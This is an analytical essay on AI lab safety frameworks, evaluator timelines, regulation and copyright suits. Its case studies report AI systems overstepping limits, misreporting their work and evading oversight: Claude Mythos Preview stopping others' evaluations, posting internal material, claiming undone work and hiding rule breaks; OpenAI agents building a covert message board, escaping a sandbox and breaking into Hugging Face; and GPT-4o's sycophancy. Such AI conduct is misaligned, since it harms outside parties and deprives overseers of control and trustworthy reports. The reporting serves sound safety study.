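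| Before internal deployment | A separate internal review; published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Extra safeguards for a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it |
| Before release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | No release of a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
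| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Can the review stop the work? | Yes, if those two people decide so | Yes, if the leadership decides so |

Both companies have gates, but neither gives its safety reviewers a veto. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and recommends what to do. Leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without the group. Reviewers therefore can't block a project by delaying their answer, the way the SPICE balloon was blocked. But the person who overrules a safety objection may also be the one who set the launch date.

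### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model, but it requires other safeguards only before release. A Critical model needs those safeguards during development as well.

The rule makes sense if nearly all the harm from a High model would come from customers. It protects less well against harm inside the company. A High model could damage OpenAI's own systems, or help an employee do so, before the safeguards designed for customers are in place.

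In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the higher threshold, Critical, for hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The tests had taken place over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement.

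OpenAI then tightened its controls on Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored it whenever it acted as an agent, including during training, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI responded quickly to the test result, but the paused activities had already begun, so the stricter controls came late for them. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for hacking. A safety researcher could have cited that rating months earlier as a reason to prepare for a Critical successor.

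Competition may also weaken the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Before the 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above medium risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the revision for paying more attention to misalignment during internal use, but criticizes it for never specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so "the PF isn't much of a commitment".

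### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also set conditions for storing a model, which matters because thieves can steal a model even when nobody is using it. If Anthropic could not meet the required standard immediately, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

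Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone because of a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

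Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it exists at a time when AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
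- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then match their level of safety.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The conditions about competitors are harder to meet. They cover two situations, a race with a clear leader and a race in which everyone is careful. They don't cover a close race with at least one careless company, where a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of the two covered situations applies.

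The collective action argument is serious. A pause by one company reduces the total danger only if its own models were a large part of that danger, or if others follow its example. But the old promise also gave researchers inside the company a rule to point to when they thought the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, they usually have to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, and competitors' progress is an accepted argument for continuing. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to continue, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the risk report.

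Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it can still choose to pause, and it has done so. In late November, chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. The delay shows that a leading lab can stop before its most expensive stage and stay in business. But the company's leaders made the decision, and it gives objectors no right to a future delay.

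#### Reports by the calendar

Frequent safety reviews can make each review worse, which makes it hard to choose a schedule. Anthropic's original policy required comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, whichever came first. It had found that the three-month schedule forced teams to keep running tests instead of improving them.

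The current reports come every three to six months and partly review past decisions. If Anthropic starts to use a risky new model internally between two reports, it must discuss in the next one whether that decision still seems reasonable. This is a good way to learn from a bad decision, but it comes too late to prevent that decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on the review that takes place before internal deployment, which lasted 24 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

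Outside reviewers usually join later still. If a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed information that an outsider would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it first. It then goes to the board and the trust, and within a week after that to the reviewers, who have 30 days to comment in public. Anthropic wants the outside review to finish before the board's. Until it does, the reviewers' comments can embarrass the company but come too late to inform its original decision.

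Anthropic's employees have a better chance to object. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators test many leading models shortly before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods stated in evaluators' reports and in system cards, the reports that labs publish with their models. The list was compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. It includes only models with disclosed testing periods, so those periods may not be typical.

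| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
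| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing; access 4 weeks before release |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and test methods. METR got access to GPT-5 about four weeks before release but tested it for only three. The UK institute had less than a sixth of the recommended time to test Claude Opus 4.6.

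Evaluators can conclude less when they have little time with a model. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, first received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. An outsider might mistake the lack of an objection for approval.

The time left after the tests matters just as much. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and finished testing o1-preview three days before that model's release. In that time a company can postpone the launch or add a filter, but it can hardly retrain the model, check that the change extends to new situations, and have the evaluators test it again. If the evaluators find a deep fault, the company has to choose between an expensive delay and a superficial repair.

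Labs can give outside testers longer access. OpenAI gave them successive versions of GPT-4o, some unfinished, starting in early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch. Unfinished versions may behave differently from the final one, so testers should still test the final version. But if they already know the model, they can spend a short final period on what has changed.

### Testing before release may still be too late

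Even 20 business days before release may be long after employees start using a model, so METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also wants them to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. METR says they should secure the weights of their current models before developing more powerful ones. It compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone has a product to sell. METR also argues that the public has a right to know what AI labs are building, which would require disclosure even if no test found a danger.

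Labs differ on the minimum that METR asks for. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether outside safety tests had taken place before or after broad internal deployment. The survey records answers from three of them. One had completed the tests before deployment, one after, and one had completed only the tests for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before.

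In the same survey, companies answered a question about the level of safety testing they required for internal use. One company had no formal requirements, and another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI cited its rule for models at the Critical level, said it had no such model, and said it expected to update its framework before reaching that level. Because the companies had an interest in looking careful, the admission of having no formal requirements is more credible than the claims of strict ones.

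### What triggers a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In Europe, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ calculations.

| Trigger | What the company has to do |
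|---|---|
| It knows that training will exceed 10²⁵ calculations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks |
| It reaches a point in development that it chose in advance | Run at least light tests (EU code) |
| It decides whether to use a model extensively in-house | Review its risk assessments and safeguards, as described in its published framework (SB 53) |
| Three months pass, or another reasonable period it has set | Send California a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
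| It releases a model | Publish a report on the model (SB 53); give the EU's AI Office a safety report (EU code) |
| It discovers a serious safety incident | Report it to California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; to New York within 72 hours |

European regulators can learn of a large model before its training ends. The American laws also apply before release, but they cover internal use only when a model is used "extensively", a word they don't define. A company that wants to postpone its review can argue that use by a few hundred employees is not yet extensive.

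None of these rules requires a company to get permission before it starts training a model. California can fine a company for breaking the law but has no procedure for approving a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power covers the model's availability on the market, not its training.

The laws may nevertheless help objectors inside companies. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A lawyer can then call the company's own schedule a legal requirement, which was the most effective argument reported in the interviews with ethics staff. The EU code also asks companies to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, which gives safety researchers an occasion to discuss the next danger before a test detects it.

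Legal force also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to put their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise says that where legal requirements differ from its policy, it will deal with them in separate documents. An objector who relies on the law may find that the stricter promise is in the voluntary document.

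### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company do not have to wait for a scheduled review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models.

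In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received such access. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

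Embedded evaluators give outsiders an early voice that the frameworks do not. An embedded evaluator can learn about a plan to weaken a safeguard while engineers are still discussing it and ask for a test while there is time to act on the result.

Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's employees. But a bank supervisor represents an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Publication may be enough to influence a company that depends on its reputation, but a report may appear after the decision it criticises. The labs also invited these evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement, so evaluators might soften their criticism to keep their access. Amodei wants governments to require this arrangement at all frontier companies, which would reduce that pressure.

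### The November 2026 proposal for government control

In June, Amodei called for governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

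The waiting period delays internal deployment, the use that worries METR most. It comes after training, so reviewers would have a finished model to test. Lotz reports that Anthropic has begun with an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. That is much longer than the 24 hours for Mythos Preview but half the four weeks that the EU code considers appropriate for outside tests. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

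Amodei's case for slowing down now depends on what researchers can learn from the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. Today's models do show it, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This matches the economists' conclusion that delay is valuable only if useful information arrives in the meantime. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

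Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The critics, however, disagree with one another.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, wants companies to slow down voluntarily if they are worried. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*). A large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a new rival can. That is a good reason to exempt small developers, but a weaker argument against rules that apply only to the few companies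 able to train frontier models.

Liability doesn't require anyone to judge a model in advance, so no official can stop a harmless one by mistake. It can also influence early design, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to listen to its lawyers from the start. But it works poorly if the damage exceeds what the company could pay, or if victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that complying with a new law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

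Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic itself. Amodei hopes its good practices will spread to other companies in a "race to the top", and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks this is a bad bargain. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A law would answer part of this objection by moving decisions to a public body, provided the companies did not write the rules.

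Whether this happens will depend on American politics. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects interest in regulation to grow when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but says the White House may resist it.

A power to block training would be the earliest official veto in AI development, and how well it worked would depend on why officials used it. Before a run, inspectors can check whether a company has secured its weights and whether it has fixed the faults found in its previous model. If officials refused permission for either of those reasons, they would have evidence, and the company could correct the problem and apply again. They would have to rely on a forecast if they refused because the next model might be too capable.

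## What reviews of AI models caught, missed and changed

Companies already have to act on forecasts and incomplete tests when someone raises doubts about a model. Five cases between 2019 and 2026 have enough public record to show who had doubts, when, and what followed.

| Case | Stage of the objection | Objectors' power | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Before release | OpenAI's leaders shared the fear | Release in four steps over nine months | No strong evidence of misuse |
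| Google's chatbots, 2020–2023 | Before release | Enough to prevent a launch until ChatGPT appeared | Hold back, then launch quickly | Google lost its lead |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Before release | Voice | Release | Withdrawn within days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Before wide internal use | Reviewers advised; research leaders decided | Go ahead after 24 hours | Worst behaviour appeared in later use |
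| OpenAI's agents, mid-2026 | During training and evaluation | Unclear | Continue | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release its trained language model, which could write several coherent paragraphs, because it feared malicious use. It published a much smaller version instead, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing the model in stages left time to study risks and benefits between versions.

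Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some people suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a language model in steps, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI used the time to learn more. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2. The average scores, from the smallest version to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The full model was hardly more convincing than the version already public, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

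OpenAI and one of its former staff disagree about whether the fear about GPT-2 was a false alarm. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the release discussions and later led policy research at the company, replied that releasing a model in steps and learning from each step was what OpenAI now recommended. He feared that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

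The record supports OpenAI's view of the danger and Brundage's view of the decision to delay release. Nothing suggests that the full model was very dangerous, although OpenAI's failure to find misuse is weak evidence because it could not monitor what people did with the model after downloading it. The alarm may have been false, but cancelling a research model would have been a much more serious mistake than delaying it by nine months. OpenAI said that more than five other groups had replicated GPT-2 by August.

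OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how misuse of GPT-3, the next model, differed from what the company had feared. Staff had prepared for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people they caught trying to misuse the model had a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Staff had also limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists wrote long articles, but a pilot study showed that the limit made little difference.

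The same staff regretted a decision made much earlier in development. They had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less thoroughly than they might have, because they regarded the model as a research tool, not a product. Before training, an objector could have asked what would happen if OpenAI later sold access to the model, without having to predict how anyone would misuse it.

### Google's chatbots before and after ChatGPT

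Google waited much longer than OpenAI. In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena and said they would not offer a public demonstration yet, citing problems with safety and bias. A more advanced chatbot, LaMDA, followed in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the engineers behind this work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for public access, but executives had refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI.

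OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff the company had to be more careful than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and had created a fast-track review process called the Green Lane.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March. An advertisement for Bard contained a false statement about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bloomberg reported in April that reviewers had judged Bard not ready. The head of the review team said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

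This case is the strongest of the five for the view that objectors slow companies down, and it is a challenge to the claim that caution does little harm. Google had a working chatbot for almost three years before ChatGPT came out but kept it from the public. Google lost its lead, and two of the chatbot's main inventors left the company.

However, the objections prevented a release but did not stop the research, so the case is evidence against giving objectors a late veto, not against giving them early influence. Safety was also only one of Google's reasons for waiting. Google earns most of its money from search, so it had a commercial reason to delay a chatbot that might replace search or embarrass the company, and nobody outside Google can say how much each reason counted.

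The success of ChatGPT doesn't prove that Google's chatbot Meena was ready. ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions. OpenAI says it developed these models for alignment research, not to make money, and that developers then overwhelmingly preferred them. If Google's reviewers had been able to require similar training, they might have helped the company release a better chatbot sooner.

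Their concerns may have been warranted. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. The lawsuit does not prove the allegation, and the product was not Google's, but a company might have avoided this kind of harm by waiting.

### A vague doubt about GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic and flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-launch reviews.

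OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. Its researchers had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no test for it.

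The update had measured well, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was that OpenAI trusted the measurements over the people who had used the model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. Because it still had the previous version, it could begin restoring it on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users who had acted on bad advice over the weekend could not undo their actions as easily.

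An earlier objection might have helped a little. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and somebody could have warned when engineers proposed it that people tend to reward flattery. But engineers tested each change in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together caused the problem, so reviewers also needed to test the finished update. The testers spoke up at a good time, but they had no measurement to support them and no power to delay the launch.

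OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy. The new rule will probably cause more false alarms, because testers will sometimes feel that something is wrong with a harmless update. That is acceptable as long as a false alarm only keeps users on the old version for another week.

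### Twenty-four hours for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had usually let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview showed early signs of unusual ability, so the company added a step. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company kept the first usable version out of the coding tools that staff run on company systems and let only a small group test it for 24 hours.

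Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They checked whether the model would steal secrets or evade safeguards, and tried it on a week's worth of real requests from staff. They found no sign that it consistently pursued bad goals, and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the advice and lifted the block. The model became available inside the company on 24 February 2026.

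The reviewers found that the model was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden task without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. But they missed the most serious behaviour. During later internal use, staff observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped everyone else's similar evaluations. In another, it posted internal material on a public website. In rare cases it broke a rule and then appeared to hide it. Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use these versions.

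Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur during long tasks, which the company's simulated tests reproduce poorly. The short deadline encouraged reviewers to look for obvious faults, and they had not rehearsed the tests on an earlier version. A small group of testers also could not give the model as many kinds of work as the whole company would. That last problem is hard to solve because the gate is meant to keep most people away from the model until the review ends.

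Monitoring during internal use found what the review had missed, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. It saw no clear case of concealment in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts in less important situations. This supports the argument for learning from small-scale use. The approach worked here partly because the damage was manageable, which Anthropic could not have known on 24 February.

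#### A restricted release and a late risk discussion

Testing also showed that Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic therefore decided against a general release and gave the model to selected organisations to improve their security. Anthropic says its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require this. It based the decision on a demonstrated ability rather than a forecast, and made it while it could still choose who got the model.

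Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It published one for Mythos on 7 April, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably a breach, because the policy never defined public deployment and there was no principled reason to exclude the partners' use from it.

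The post draws a less certain conclusion about the 30-day deadline for riskier internal models. Six weeks passed between the first internal use and publication. But the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model was risky enough, and the policy set no time limit for that decision, so the deadline was hard to miss. According to the post, such details matter little for the largest risks, except as a sign of whether an organisation can follow its own checklist.

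Anthropic promised to repeat the early review for later models, with rehearsals and more tests in the tools that staff use. It has since begun trialling a 14-day wait, which should help reviewers find more than the obvious faults. Reviewers will still not see the variety of work that exposed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview unless more people use each new model in a sealed environment during the wait.

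### Break-ins before any release gate

OpenAI had a similar surprise in the summer of 2026, when it paused internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff had seen failures that the existing tests did not cover, so OpenAI built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks.

A more serious failure involved research models that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was training and testing them as agents in sealed computer environments, where most were supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May an agent left a note for others in a shared store of software packages. Agents turned the store into a message board and found a way through it to the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

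On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. By 8 July the evaluations were running again and the agents had a new board.

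Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios, and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, after another alert.

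A review before release could not have prevented this, because the harm happened before such a review would have taken place, and the main model involved was never going to get one. The evaluation was itself a safety measure, meant to show OpenAI how well its models could hack so that it could choose the right safeguards for customers. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

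The best time to object was when staff planned the evaluation. A safety researcher could have asked why OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most internal coding agents but not of the agents in this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The researcher could also have asked what an agent should do if a task had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Both questions seem more obvious now than they would have in May, but a researcher could have asked them without predicting an attack on another company.

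Some of the problem began in training. In one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded them when this worked. Reviewers who looked only at the finished model's score would not have noticed what it had learned from this.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but for the most severe alerts, the people on call should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

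The new rule gives the people on call a veto, but one so narrow and temporary that a false alarm costs little.

### What stays out of the public record

All five cases became public for reasons that make them atypical. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started flattering users. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI announced its involvement. Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If OpenAI's agents had attacked only OpenAI, the public might not have heard about any of these hacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

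Successful objections attract much less attention. If a researcher persuades engineers to move a coding agent's tests to a safer folder, nothing goes wrong and nobody writes a report. Projects that companies abandon are also hard to trace. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic described in a system card without making it generally available, so the public has no system card for any earlier model that the company did not release.

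None of the groups that copied GPT-2 had released a full-sized version by August 2019, but OpenAI named only a few of the organisations working on similar models. It explained that talking to other organisations about these models was difficult because the systems were confidential and it was often unclear whom to contact. Some groups may have held back for safety, and others because they saw no profit in a release.

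The gaps make reviews look worse than they are, because the news covers their failures but not their successes. In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, reviewers at the late gate caught 18 of 20 flawed projects. If newspapers reported only the two they missed, readers would conclude that the gate never worked. The gaps also hide some of the harm objectors do, because a good project stopped by mistake leaves little public record. Google's chatbots are an exception, because a rival's success revealed what the company had been holding back. The five cases can therefore show how reviews fail or succeed, but not how often.

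The companies also wrote much of the record. Their admissions are fairly credible, because OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it overruled its testers, or Anthropic by admitting that its review missed the worst behaviour. But each company chose what to admit and how much detail to give.

Outside investigators face some of the same limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted free use of its models but no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says its team worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

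A record of objections and responses could reduce these biases if an outsider checked a sample that included cancelled projects and alerts that staff dismissed. At OpenAI, the record would show how many alerts like the one on 27 June had turned out to be harmless. Anyone judging the on-call staff's decision would need to know that number.

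## Legal objections to training data

Lawsuits can reveal objections that a company would not publish, because the other side can demand internal messages and question staff under oath. Two American copyright cases, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, revealed internal objections to the choice of training data. Both companies copied books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free book downloads regardless of copyright.

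Each company claimed fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

### How Anthropic got its books

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic built its library. In early 2021, within weeks of the company's founding, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June, Mann downloaded at least five million more copies from a site called Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but chief executive Dario Amodei wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

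Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Instead, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

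Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, because a language model serves a very different purpose from a book and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their text. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital file replaced a paper copy. He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and ordered a trial on that part of the case.

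Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file and deleted it immediately. But he did not need to settle that question, because Anthropic had kept copies it no longer planned to train on.

No jury tested these facts. Alsup had to interpret disputed evidence in the authors' favour because Anthropic had asked for an early ruling, and the two sides agreed to settle in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the terms in July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each, and must destroy the pirated files. The copyright owners give up their claims over past copying, but can still sue over anything Claude writes and over Anthropic's conduct since 25 August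 2025.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and filed their own lawsuits. Several parties appealed the approval order in August, mostly over lawyers' fees, and these appeals could delay the payments.

### Meta's engineers and LibGen

Meta first tried to obtain licences for books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, according to the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). But the right to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. Some publishers did not reply, and only one named a price.

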